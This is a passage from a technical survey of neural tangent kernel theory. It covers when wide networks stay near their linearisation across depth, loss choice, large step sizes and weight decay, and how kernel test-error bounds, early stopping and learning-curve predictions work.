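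Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that a deep network can follow NTK theory only in the ordered phase. However, little can be inferred about a whole training run from its first step. When Seleznova and Kutyniok trained 20-layer networks of width 300 on MNIST, the kernel changed appreciably even in the ordered phase. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, found the same in convolutional tanh networks trained to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs. In their ordered networks with 256 channels, adding layers increased the kernel matrix's rotation by the end of training tenfold but hardly changed the initial fluctuation.

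Slow training may partly explain this, since deep ordered networks need more steps and the deepest ones did not train at all. At critical initialisation, the initial fluctuation of the convolutional kernels depended mainly on the ratio of depth to channels, as the theory for fully connected networks suggests, but their rotation did not. A small fluctuation at initialisation therefore does not show that the kernel will stay fixed during training.

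### Infinite width first, then depth

Letting the width go to infinity before the depth removes all the randomness, since $L/m$ is then zero, but it creates a different problem. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) shows that the limiting kernel is trivial. For a ReLU network and inputs of length one, scale the kernel so that $K(x,x)=L$. In deep layers, the entry $S_L$ for two different inputs approximately follows

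$$S_{L+1}=\Bigl(1-\frac3L\Bigr)S_L+1,$$

whose solution grows like $L/4$. Relative to the diagonal, every pair of distinct inputs ends up with similarity ¼, however close or far apart the inputs are. A new input then looks equally similar to all the training examples, and the kernel can no longer generalise.

In 2025, St-Arnaud and colleagues re-examined this limit and proved that the similarity approaches ¼ at rate $1/L$. They also argued that depth need not ruin the predictor if it grows slowly with the dataset and training stops early. Depth should be at most of order $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of two training inputs after the first ReLU layer. Training should stop well before $1/\lambda_0$, so that the smallest eigenvalues do not destabilise the prediction.

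The permitted depth can be very small. In the paper's example, with about a billion random points in 128 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is at most 1.37. Unless the unspecified constant is large, the guarantee covers deep networks only when some training inputs nearly coincide. It also requires widths far greater than the depth, so it does not contradict Hanin and Nica.

### Residual networks, recurrences and transformers

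A residual network adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Multiplying every added term by $1/\sqrt L$ stops the randomness from accumulating with depth. In a linear residual network with this scaling, each layer changes the squared length of the signal by a random factor with variance about $4/(Lm)$, so $L$ layers together contribute about $4/m$. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) found in experiments that, without the factor, activity diverged with depth at a fixed learning rate.

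In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) proved that this robustness persists during training. After any fixed number of steps with clipped gradients, the output is within order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt L$ of a single limit, however depth and width grow relative to each other. Without clipping, rare draws make the mean squared output infinite in the limit of large depth, though the output still converges in probability. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) reports an error of order $1/L+1/m$ for nonlinear residual networks after 30 passes through CIFAR-10.

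Neither result extends lazy training to deep networks, because both use scalings under which features keep changing at infinite width, so the limit is not the linearised network. In a related theorem, Chizat (2025) proved in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* that very deep residual networks train as if their hidden layers were infinitely wide, whatever their actual width, because the neurons of all layers act together. This theorem does include a lazy case. If the scale of the added terms is large, the limiting model becomes linear in its parameters.

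Infinite-width theory fails at a smaller depth for recurrent networks than for fully connected ones, because recurrent networks apply the same random matrix at every step. For linear recurrences of width $m$, *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) finds that the theory fails after about $\sqrt m$ steps. At width 10,000 that is on the order of a hundred steps, whereas a fully connected network would need thousands of layers before the theory failed.

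There is little evidence on transformers. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, studied a simplified attention layer followed by a two-layer ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, the trained network moved away from the NTK predictor as its width increased. They calculate that agreement would take more than $10^{29}$ neurons, but they derive this figure from a concentration inequality, which gives a sufficient width, not a necessary one. Their attention layer also has no trainable weights and mixes whole training examples instead of the parts of one input. The model is therefore an ordinary two-layer network on transformed data, and its initial kernel does converge as $m$ grows. However, the transformation cubes the condition number of the data, and small eigenvalues make any kernel approximation harder.

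*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) extends a leading correction of order $1/m$ to transformers trained with weight decay and added noise. The correction is to the Gaussian process kernel of the outputs, not to the NTK, and it assumes squared error and a prediction for one token at a time. Minoza and colleagues cite a proof that a single softmax attention layer has a non-Gaussian limit, so the Gaussian starting point can fail. In the joint limits of *Sliding Networks* (2026), whose equations cover attention, the signals passed between layers stay Gaussian under stochastic gradient descent but generally not under Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes. None of these works gives a depth-to-width rule for the tangent kernel of a trained softmax transformer.

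## Classification losses, large steps and long training

The proofs for the square loss require the training errors to decay exponentially, so that the weights travel only a finite distance, and the step size to stay below the stability limit. Practitioners often violate both conditions by training classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, whose errors decay much more slowly, and taking steps at which the linearised network would diverge.

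### Why the logits keep growing

Consider two classes with labels $y_i\in\{0,1\}$. The network's output $f(x)$, called a logit, gives class 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Let $z_i=(2y_i-1)f(x_i)$, which is positive when the network favours the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell=\sum_i\ln\left(1+e^{-z_i}\right).$$

Each term keeps falling as $z_i$ grows and never reaches zero, so no finite logits minimise the loss. Under gradient flow,

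$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=\sum_jK_t(x,x_j)\,(2y_j-1)\,u_j,\qquad u_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{z_j}}.$$

The probability $u_j$ that the network gives to the wrong class takes the place of the residual.

With a single example, a kernel fixed at 1 and an initial output of zero, the logit $z$ satisfies $z+e^z=1+t$. It reaches 2.2 at time 10, 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000. The logit grows like $\ln t$, while $u$ falls like $1/t$. In the square-loss proof, the weights stopped moving because the residual had a finite integral over time. Here the weights never stop moving, even in the linearised network, because the integral of $1/t$ is infinite.

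### A contradiction at infinite time

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this growth eventually carries the kernel away from its limit. Their theorem covers fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width under gradient flow. For any initial weights, some pair of training inputs satisfies

$$\sup_{t\ge0}|K_t(x,x')-K^\infty(x,x')|\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

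The right-hand side does not contain $m$, so widening the network does not help.

To prove it, suppose that every entry of the kernel matrix $H_t$ stays closer to the NTK than this throughout training. Then $H_t$ differs from the NTK matrix by at most $\lambda_0/2$ in operator norm, so its smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least $(\lambda_0/2)\|u\|^2$. If it levelled off at a positive value, $\|u\|^2$ would stay above some positive constant and the loss would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the loss goes to zero and every training logit goes to plus or minus infinity.

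A logit is the sum of $m$ products, each an output weight times the activation of a neuron in the last hidden layer. A finite sum can only become unbounded if one of its terms does, so some activation or the output weight of some active neuron must be unbounded. An activation is the logit's gradient with respect to an output weight, and an output weight times $\sqrt{2/m}$ is its gradient with respect to an active neuron's bias. The kernel $K_t(x_i,x_i)$ contains the squares of both gradients, so it is also unbounded, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed near the NTK.

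With $n=16$ examples and $\lambda_0=0.05$, roughly the value Zhu estimated for a two-layer tanh network, the guaranteed drift is only 0.0001. Bounding the norm of the change by $n$ times its largest entry would raise it to $\lambda_0/n$, or 0.003. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the kernel goes to infinity, since its smallest eigenvalue might instead fall towards zero. Earlier results cited by Plenk and colleagues show that the kernel does go to infinity for bias-free ReLU networks that come to classify all the training data correctly. The weights go to infinity while their direction converges, and with $q$ layers of weights the kernel grows as the power $2(q-1)$ of the weights' norm. The question remains open for the networks of Yu and colleagues, because they have biases.

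Their experiments suggest unbounded growth. They trained a network of width 2,000 on six points of a circle with alternating labels, and the logits were still growing at all six after 10,000 epochs. For a network of width 500 that separates odd from even MNIST digits, they tracked the kernel at three inputs over 100,000 epochs and saw it diverge from its early values.

### The order of width and time

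A run that stops at a fixed time $T$ behaves differently. Since no $u_j$ exceeds 1, the weights of a smooth network move at a speed of at most $B\sqrt n$, where $B$ bounds the gradient matrix as in the square-loss proof. By time $T$ they have covered at most $B\sqrt n\,T$, and the kernel matrix has drifted by at most $2B^3\sqrt n\,T/\sqrt m$. This vanishes as the width grows, and the argument doesn't use $\lambda_0$ at all. Together with the convergence of the initial kernel, it gives

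$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sup_{t\le T}|K_t-K^\infty|=0\quad\text{for every fixed }T,$$

although for every fixed $m$ the supremum over all times stays above $\lambda_0/2n^2$. The two statements are compatible because a wider network takes longer to drift by a given amount.

The logarithmic growth of the logits suggests a rough estimate of how long training can run before the kernel changes substantially. If the weights move by about $\ln t$, the kernel of a network of width $m$ drifts by about $\ln t/\sqrt m$, which reaches order one only when $t$ is around $e^{\sqrt m}$. This estimate sets all constants to 1, but it fits the MNIST experiment reasonably well. In that experiment $\sqrt m$ is about 22, and with a step size of 0.5 the logarithm of the training time is about 11, so one would expect a visible drift. At width 10,000 the same estimate gives a time of $e^{100}$, which is too long to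 reach in practice.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the NTK is not a good tool for studying classification networks. Their theorem supports this for training that never stops, but it does not rule out NTK-based guarantees for a classifier whose training stops once it separates the classes by a sufficient margin.

### Two ways to restore a uniform bound

Plenk and colleagues showed in 2026 that a small change to the objective restores a bound for all time. One option is to add the penalty $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial weights. The other is to use labels that give every class positive probability, as in label smoothing, which might replace the labels 1 and 0 by 0.95 and 0.05. In either case, for a sufficiently wide network with smooth activations and a linear output layer, with high probability,

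$$\sup_{t\ge0}|f_t(x)-f_{\mathrm{lin},t}(x)|\;\le\;C\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}.$$

Both changes give the loss a minimum at finite logits. In the one-example model above, a penalty with $\beta=0.01$ stops the logit at 3.4, where the correct class has a probability of 97%. Smoothed labels of 0.95 and 0.05 stop it at 2.9. This does not contradict the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which assumes labels of exactly 0 or 1 and no penalty. Its proof fails for the modified objectives at the step where the logits go to infinity.

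The proof with the penalty follows Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' proof for the square loss, in which the penalty's curvature outweighs the network's. It also needs the loss to be convex in the logits, as cross-entropy is, so that the loss adds no negative curvature. Plenk and colleagues give a counterexample with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability. For a single training example with target probability ½, $\beta=0.01$ and an initial logit of 5.5, the penalised loss has minima at logits of 0.98 and 5.24 and a maximum at 2.47. If a network and its linearisation ended up on opposite sides of such a maximum, they would settle far apart, however small the gap between them had been.

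The constant $C$ grows quickly as the penalty weakens. The proof limits the movement of the weights to a multiple of $1/\beta$, which makes $C$ grow like $1/\beta^3$, so dividing $\beta$ by 10 can raise the required width by a factor of a million. Much of this increase comes from loose estimates in the proof. In the one-example model with $\beta=0.01$, the proof allows a movement of 100, while the linearised weights move by only 3.4. A simpler argument lowers the limit to $\sqrt{2\ln2/\beta}\approx12$, because the penalised loss never exceeds its initial value of $\ln 2$.

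For smoothed labels without a penalty, the proof requires a lower bound $\mu$ on how steep the loss is away from its minimum. Plenk and colleagues obtain $\mu=\tfrac12e^{-\ell_0/p}$, where $\ell_0$ bounds the initial loss and $p$ is the smallest label probability. With one example and $p=0.05$, $\mu$ is $5\times10^{-7}$, far below the curvature of 0.0475 at the minimum. Since $\ell_0$ sums the loss over all examples, $\mu$ also shrinks exponentially with the size of the training set.

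Plenk and colleagues also observed this difference between the two remedies when they repeated the odd-or-even MNIST experiment with a four-layer network. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels and settled with smoothed labels after changing appreciably. With a penalty of $\beta=0.01$, it remained almost constant, even at a fairly low width.

With more than two classes, adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not control the average logit. For smoothed labels without a penalty, Plenk and colleagues therefore compare the logits after subtracting their average, which is enough to bound the gap in the probabilities. With the penalty, the trained network approximates the function $g$ that minimises

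$$\ell(g)+\tfrac12\beta\,\|g-f_0\|^2,$$

where the norm is the RKHS norm of the NTK. This is kernel logistic regression centred on the initial network. It has no closed-form solution like the one for the square loss, but it is a convex problem.

### Steps above the stability limit

A step size $\eta$ above 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix makes the linearised network diverge under the square loss. A real network can survive such steps. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how with a two-layer network that has no activation function. Its weights are two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length $m$ with standard Gaussian entries, and it trains on the single input $x=1$ with label 0, so

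$$f=\frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt m},\qquad \ell=\frac{f^2}{2},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{m}.$$

$\Lambda$ is the tangent kernel, here a single number that starts near 2. One step of gradient descent replaces $u$ by $u-\eta fv/\sqrt m$ and $v$ by $v-\eta fu/\sqrt m$. Multiplying out gives two exact equations:

$$f_{k+1}=\left(1-\eta\Lambda_k+\frac{\eta^2f_k^2}{m}\right)f_k,\qquad \Lambda_{k+1}=\Lambda_k+\frac{\eta f_k^2}{m}\,(\eta\Lambda_k-4).$$

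At infinite width the terms with $1/m$ disappear, so the kernel is constant. The output then shrinks if $\eta<2/\Lambda_0$ and grows without limit if $\eta>2/\Lambda_0$.

At finite width, the growth stops. When $\eta$ is between $2/\Lambda_0$ and $4/\Lambda_0$, the factor $\eta\Lambda_k-4$ is negative, so every step lowers the kernel. The reductions are negligible until $f^2$ becomes comparable to $m$, and then they are large. Once $\Lambda$ falls below $2/\eta$, the output shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. For $m=10{,}000$, $\eta=1.5$, $\Lambda_0=2$ and $f_0=1$, the equations give the following run.

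| Step | Output | Loss | Kernel $\Lambda$ | Output of the linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 125 | 1.99 | 16 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 1,361 | 1.80 | 64 |
| 7 | −56.7 | 1,609 | 1.27 | −128 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 52 | 0.26 | 256 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1,048,576 |

The loss rises by a factor of more than 3,000 before it falls. Training ends at a point where the curvature, which the kernel measures, is less than a tenth of its initial value. The linearised network has no such point, because all its minima have the same curvature under the square loss. The weights also move much farther than in lazy training. The length of the combined weight vector drops from 141 to about 39, so the vector moves by at least 102, whereas small steps would have moved it by about 0.7.

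More width only delays the effect. The output has to grow from order 1 to order $\sqrt m$, and here it doubles with each step, so the kernel starts to change after about 7 steps at width 10,000 and about 13 at width 100 million. For a fixed number of steps, a wide enough network follows its linearisation even though training diverges for both. If the number of steps grows like $\log m$, the linearisation fails at every width. Finite-width corrections in powers of $1/m$ do not help, because all the terms become comparable once $f^2$ reaches order $m$.

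At step sizes above $4/\Lambda_0$, the kernel and the output both grow and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on deep networks with the square loss, taking $\Lambda_0$ as the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by $n$. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and in a large residual network, behaviour changed near $2/\Lambda_0$, as predicted, and the loss rose for fewer than 10 steps. ReLU networks diverged only above roughly $12/\Lambda_0$, which the model does not explain. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change at $2/\Lambda_0$ to a phase transition that becomes sharper as width grows.

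It is less clear whether the flatter minimum improves test accuracy. Lewkowycz and colleagues always found the best accuracy at step sizes above $2/\Lambda_0$ when they fixed the number of steps, but this comparison favours large steps, which cover more training time. When they fixed the training time $\eta T$ instead, a residual network still did best above this threshold once they lowered the step size at the end. A convolutional network performed equally well at all step sizes up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature.

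After the catapult, training can become nearly linear again. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 512 MNIST digits and linearised it at step 10 instead of step 0. The linearised model matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about $4/\Lambda_0$. But early training has changed the model's kernel in a data-dependent way, so a test-error bound for the NTK does not carry over to it.

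*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) studies classification theoretically and finds a catapult effect with logistic and exponential losses that depends on how separable the data are. It leaves open whether this holds for nonlinear networks.

Experiments have also revealed a related pattern called the edge of stability, in which the curvature starts below $2/\eta$, rises to about that value during training and then hovers there. With a label of 0, the two-layer model cannot reproduce the rise, because its kernel only falls when $\eta\Lambda<4$. For a general label $y$, the kernel changes in one step by

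$$\frac{-4\eta f(f-y)+\eta^2(f-y)^2\Lambda}{m},$$

which is positive while the output lies between 0 and the label. If outputs and labels are of order one, however, the total rise over a converging run is only of order $1/m$. In this model a wide network that starts well below the threshold therefore never reaches it. Reaching the edge of stability requires the kernel to change by more than lazy training permits.

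### Weight decay and gradient noise

Standard weight decay uses the penalty $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta\|^2$, which pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. Under the NTK scaling, the initial weight vector has length of order $\sqrt m$, while fitting the data moves it by only order one. In a very wide network the decay therefore dominates, and $\theta_t\approx e^{-\beta t}\theta_0$. For a bias-free ReLU network with $q$ layers of weights, the kernel then shrinks like $e^{-2(q-1)\beta t}$, so stopping at a fixed time keeps it nearly constant only if $\beta t$ is small.

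Plenk and colleagues cite *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (2020) for the end result, which is that an infinitely wide network trained this way predicts zero everywhere. The two-layer linear model shows why. Producing an output $f$ requires a penalty of at least $\beta|u\cdot v|=\beta\sqrt m\,|f|$, which grows with width. For a label of 1, the output that minimises the penalised loss is

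$$f=\max\left(0,\;1-\beta\sqrt m\right).$$

With $\beta=0.01$, the optimal output is 0.5 at width 2,500 and zero at widths of 10,000 or more. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that sufficiently strong feature learning prevents the output from collapsing to zero in this way. Under the mean-field scaling, averaging the penalty over neurons makes it $\beta|f|$ in the linear model at any width.

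Adding random noise to the gradients can also prevent the collapse. In *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) combine weight decay with independent Gaussian noise in every weight. They set the noise level so that, without data, the noise spreads the weights exactly as much as the decay shrinks them. Each weight gradually loses its dependence on its initial value, but the distribution of the weights remains the initial Gaussian. The kernel of a very wide network is an average over that distribution, so it can stay nearly constant even though every weight has moved far from where it started.

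Their network has infinitely many neurons, smooth activations and the mean-field scaling, with its output multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. Training minimises the square loss plus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the weights is from the initial one. If $\alpha$ is large enough, then at all times

$$\ell(t)\;\le\;2\,\ell(0)\,e^{-2\alpha^2\lambda_0t/n}+A\,\frac{\beta^2n^2}{\alpha^2\lambda_0^2},$$

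where $\ell$ is the average loss and $A$ does not depend on $\alpha$ or $t$. The loss decays exponentially to a floor instead of to zero, and a larger $\alpha$ lowers the floor. The divergence from the initial distribution stays of order $n^2/(\alpha^2\lambda_0^2)$. Chen and colleagues also bound the distance between the training outputs and those of the fixed kernel uniformly in time.

The order of limits matters here too. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt m$ would give the NTK scaling, but Chen and colleagues let the width $m$ go to infinity while $\alpha$ stays fixed. In a finite network, the random weights make the output fluctuate by about $\alpha/\sqrt m$, so their limit approximates the network well only if $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\sqrt m$. Their noise is also independent across weights and constant over time, unlike the noise from sampling training examples in stochastic gradient descent.

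## Test-error bounds for the infinite-width kernel

Replacing the network with the kernel predictor makes the problem linear, and theorists estimate the test error in three ways. The first uses the norm of the fitted function, which can be computed from the training data. The second assumes the target function has a certain smoothness and derives how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows. The third uses the kernel's whole spectrum to predict the error itself. None of the three accounts for how wide the network must be for the replacement to be accurate.

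### A bound from the distance travelled

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora and colleagues considered the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and inputs of length one. The loss may be any function between 0 and 1 that vanishes for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. If the network is wide enough and trains for a time of order $\log(n/\delta)/\lambda_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected loss on new data is at most

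$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\top}(H^\infty)^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The width does not appear in the bound, and anyone with the training data can compute the leading term before training starts.

If its output starts at zero, the linearised network computes $\nabla f_0(x)\cdot v$, where $v$ is the displacement of its weights from initialisation. As before, training ends at a displacement of length $B=\sqrt{y^{\top}H^{-1}y}$, which is also the RKHS norm of the fitted function. The trained function therefore belongs to the class of functions $\nabla f_0(x)\cdot v$ with $\|v\|\le B$.

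Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions $\mathcal F$ can fit pure noise. Give each training input a random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ and let the class do its best to match them:

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Bigl[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_if(x_i)\Bigr].$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R(\mathcal F)$ is zero for a single function and one for a class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can match every pattern of signs. For displacements of length at most $B$, the best match to signs $\varepsilon_i$ is $B\,\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\nabla f_0(x_i)\|$. The cross terms in the squared norm average to zero, leaving $\sum_iK(x_i,x_i)=n/2$, so after dividing by $n$ the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt{2n}$. By a standard theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class has test loss at most its training loss plus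 $2\mathcal R(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. The training loss is zero, so the leading term of the bound is $2B/\sqrt{2n}$.

With $n=1000$ and labels of $\pm1$, $\|y\|^2=1000$. The diagonal entries of $H^\infty$ are all ½, so its average eigenvalue is 0.5. If the labels lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 250, then $y^{\top}H^{-1}y=4$ and the leading term is about 0.09. If the eigenvalue is 0.5 instead, $y^{\top}H^{-1}y=2000$ and the leading term is 2, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. Even in the first case, the confidence term of the standard theorem adds about 0.15 at 99% confidence.

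For some targets, the norm stays bounded however many examples there are. Arora and colleagues show that labels $y=(b\cdot x)^p$, where $b$ is a unit vector and $p$ is 1 or even, have a norm of at most $3p$. The leading term then falls below 0.1 after 1,800 examples for a linear function and 7,200 for a quadratic one. The result excludes higher odd powers because the kernel's power series contains only the first power and the even ones.

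### True and random labels

To test the bound, Arora and colleagues trained networks of width 10,000 on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors of $H^\infty$, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them, and gradient descent fitted the true labels much faster. As they randomised more of the labels, the bound's leading term rose in nearly the same pattern as the test error.

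It is easier for the bound to match the trend in test error than its level. Random $\pm1$ labels have an average squared projection of 1 on every eigenvector, so $y^{\top}H^{-1}y$ averages $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$. Since the eigenvalues average 0.5, this sum is at least $2n$, and the leading term is 2 or more for any set of inputs. If only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, the noise alone still contributes at least $2n(2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)$ on average. The leading term therefore reaches 0.5, the error of guessing between two equally common classes, once about 3% of labels are random. At 13% it reaches 1, although a classifier using the true rule would then disagree with fewer than 7% of all the labels, including the random ones.

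*To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) extends this criticism to classical norm-based bounds in general. These bounds may describe kernels that fit noiseless data, but they cannot explain the paper's experiments, in which kernel classifiers that fitted every training label had close to the best possible test error even at high levels of label noise. A large norm is therefore weak evidence that a kernel predictor will have high test error.

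### Rates from the smoothness of the target

The second approach treats noise separately from the target. It uses the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ over the whole input distribution, which satisfy $\mathbb E_{x'}[K(x,x')\phi_i(x')]=\mu_i\phi_i(x)$ and have mean square 1. For large $n$, the leading eigenvalues of $H^\infty$ are close to $n\mu_i$. The target expands in these eigenfunctions as $f_\rho=\sum_ic_i\phi_i$. Two exponents describe the problem, in the form Zhou and colleagues use.

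The source condition says how smooth the target is for this kernel. It holds with exponent $\beta$ if

$$\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\mu_i^{2\beta}}\le\text{constant}.$$

At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the sum is the squared RKHS norm of the target. A larger $\beta$ requires the target to be more concentrated on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and a smaller one allows targets outside the RKHS.

The effective dimension says how rich the kernel is:

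$$N(\lambda)=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}\le\text{constant}\cdot\lambda^{-\gamma}.$$

Each term is close to 1 if $\mu_i$ is far above $\lambda$ and close to 0 if it is far below, so $N(\lambda)$ roughly counts the directions with eigenvalues above $\lambda$. If the eigenvalues fall like $i^{-1/\gamma}$, the exponent is $\gamma$. Every bounded kernel satisfies the condition with $\gamma=1$.

Under these two conditions, the minimax rate for the excess risk is

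$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+\gamma}}.$$

Minimax means that no method, kernel-based or otherwise, can guarantee a faster rate over all problems that meet the conditions. *Optimal learning rates for Kernel Conjugate Gradient regression* (2010) states the lower bound in this form. The classic 2007 proof that penalised kernel regression attains the rate contained a mistake in its bound on the effective dimension. *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (Sutherland, 2017) corrects the mistake and shows that the main theorem still holds.

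According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), the RKHS of the ReLU NTK on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions is a Sobolev space of smoothness $(d+1)/2$, which means roughly that its functions have that many square-integrable derivatives. For evenly spread inputs and a target with $s$ derivatives, the exponents are $\beta=s/(d+1)$ and $\gamma=d/(d+1)$, and the rate becomes $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With two derivatives in 100 dimensions, the excess risk falls like $n^{-1/26}$, so halving it requires about 67 million times as much data. This rate is optimal for that class of targets, so the kernel is not the cause of the slow learning. Learning faster requires a target with more structure than two derivatives, though a fixed kernel may not be able to exploit that structure.

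### Why early stopping attains the rate

If the loss is an average over the examples, training fits the target along $\phi_i$ at rate $\mu_i$, so by time $t$ the kernel predictor has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\mu_it}$ of that component. The squared error has two parts if we ignore the difference between the sample and the full distribution.

The part of the target not yet learned contributes $\sum_ic_i^2e^{-2\mu_it}$. The source condition bounds this sum by a constant times the maximum of $\mu^{2\beta}e^{-2\mu t}$, which occurs at $\mu=\beta/t$ and is of order $t^{-2\beta}$.

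The noise contributes the other part. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels puts an error of about $(\sigma^2/n)(1-e^{-\mu_it})^2$ into each direction. The sum is at most $2\sigma^2N(1/t)/n$, which is of order $t^\gamma/n$. Longer training shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, and they balance at

$$t\asymp n^{\frac{1}{2\beta+\gamma}},$$

where both equal the minimax rate. A full proof must also control the error from estimating the eigenfunctions on a finite sample. Zhou and colleagues assume $2\beta+\gamma>1$, under which the stopping time grows more slowly than $n$.

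Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) illustrate both parts with a small linear experiment in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks*. They fitted a linear model to 200 noisy examples with 500 features, where only a five-dimensional subspace carried information. The test error fell steeply in the first few steps, as training fitted the five informative directions, and then rose slowly as it fitted noise along the rest.

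Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared RKHS norm instead of stopping early, learns a fraction $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$ of the target along each direction. With $\lambda=1/t$ the two methods behave similarly except along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, where ridge leaves a fraction of order $\lambda$ unlearned, while the fraction gradient flow leaves shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. Ridge therefore cannot benefit from smoothness beyond $\beta=1$. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proved this saturation effect for any choice of penalty.

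| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Stopping time | Excess risk, early stopping | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| ½ | ½ | $n^{2/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| 2 | ½ | $n^{2/9}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ | $n^{-4/5}$ |

*On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) shows that when the dimension grows with the sample size, ridge can already be suboptimal for $\beta$ above ½, while kernel gradient flow stays optimal up to small factors. In experiments with a very smooth target, *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) found that gradient flow had a smaller maximum error than ridge with $\lambda=1/t$.

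$\beta$ is unknown in practice, so the stopping-time formula can't be applied directly. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) gives a rule that uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and attains the minimax rate for Sobolev spaces. Other rules stop training when the training error has fallen to about the noise level. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) extends a rule of this type to two-layer networks close to their kernel limit, with an additional logarithmic factor in the width.

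### Predicting the learning curve

A rate leaves out constants, and a minimax rate describes the hardest target in a class. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, asked instead for the error on a given target, averaged over random training sets. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the answer in a simpler form and included label noise. For a ridge penalty $\delta\ge0$, find the number $\nu$ that solves

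$$n=\sum_ip_i+\frac{\delta}{\nu},\qquad p_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\nu}.$$

On average the predictor recovers a fraction $p_i$ of the target along $\phi_i$, which they call the learnability of that direction. The expected squared error on new noisy labels is

$$E_0\Bigl(\sum_i(1-p_i)^2c_i^2+\sigma^2\Bigr),\qquad E_0=\frac{n}{n-\sum_ip_i^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$, so a kernel that learns some functions better must learn others worse. Unlike the error formula, this conservation law has a rigorous proof, by Simon and colleagues, for any kernel and any finite sample.

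To illustrate the effect of noise in the formula, suppose a kernel has one strong direction with eigenvalue 0.25 and another 0.25 spread evenly over $D$ weak directions. The target lies along the strong direction, and the predictor fits 1,000 noisy labels exactly. It learns more than 99.9% of the target in both cases below, but the noise has very different effects.

| Weak directions $D$ | Learnability of each | $E_0$ | Excess squared error |
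|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 | $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.002 | $0.002\,\sigma^2$ |

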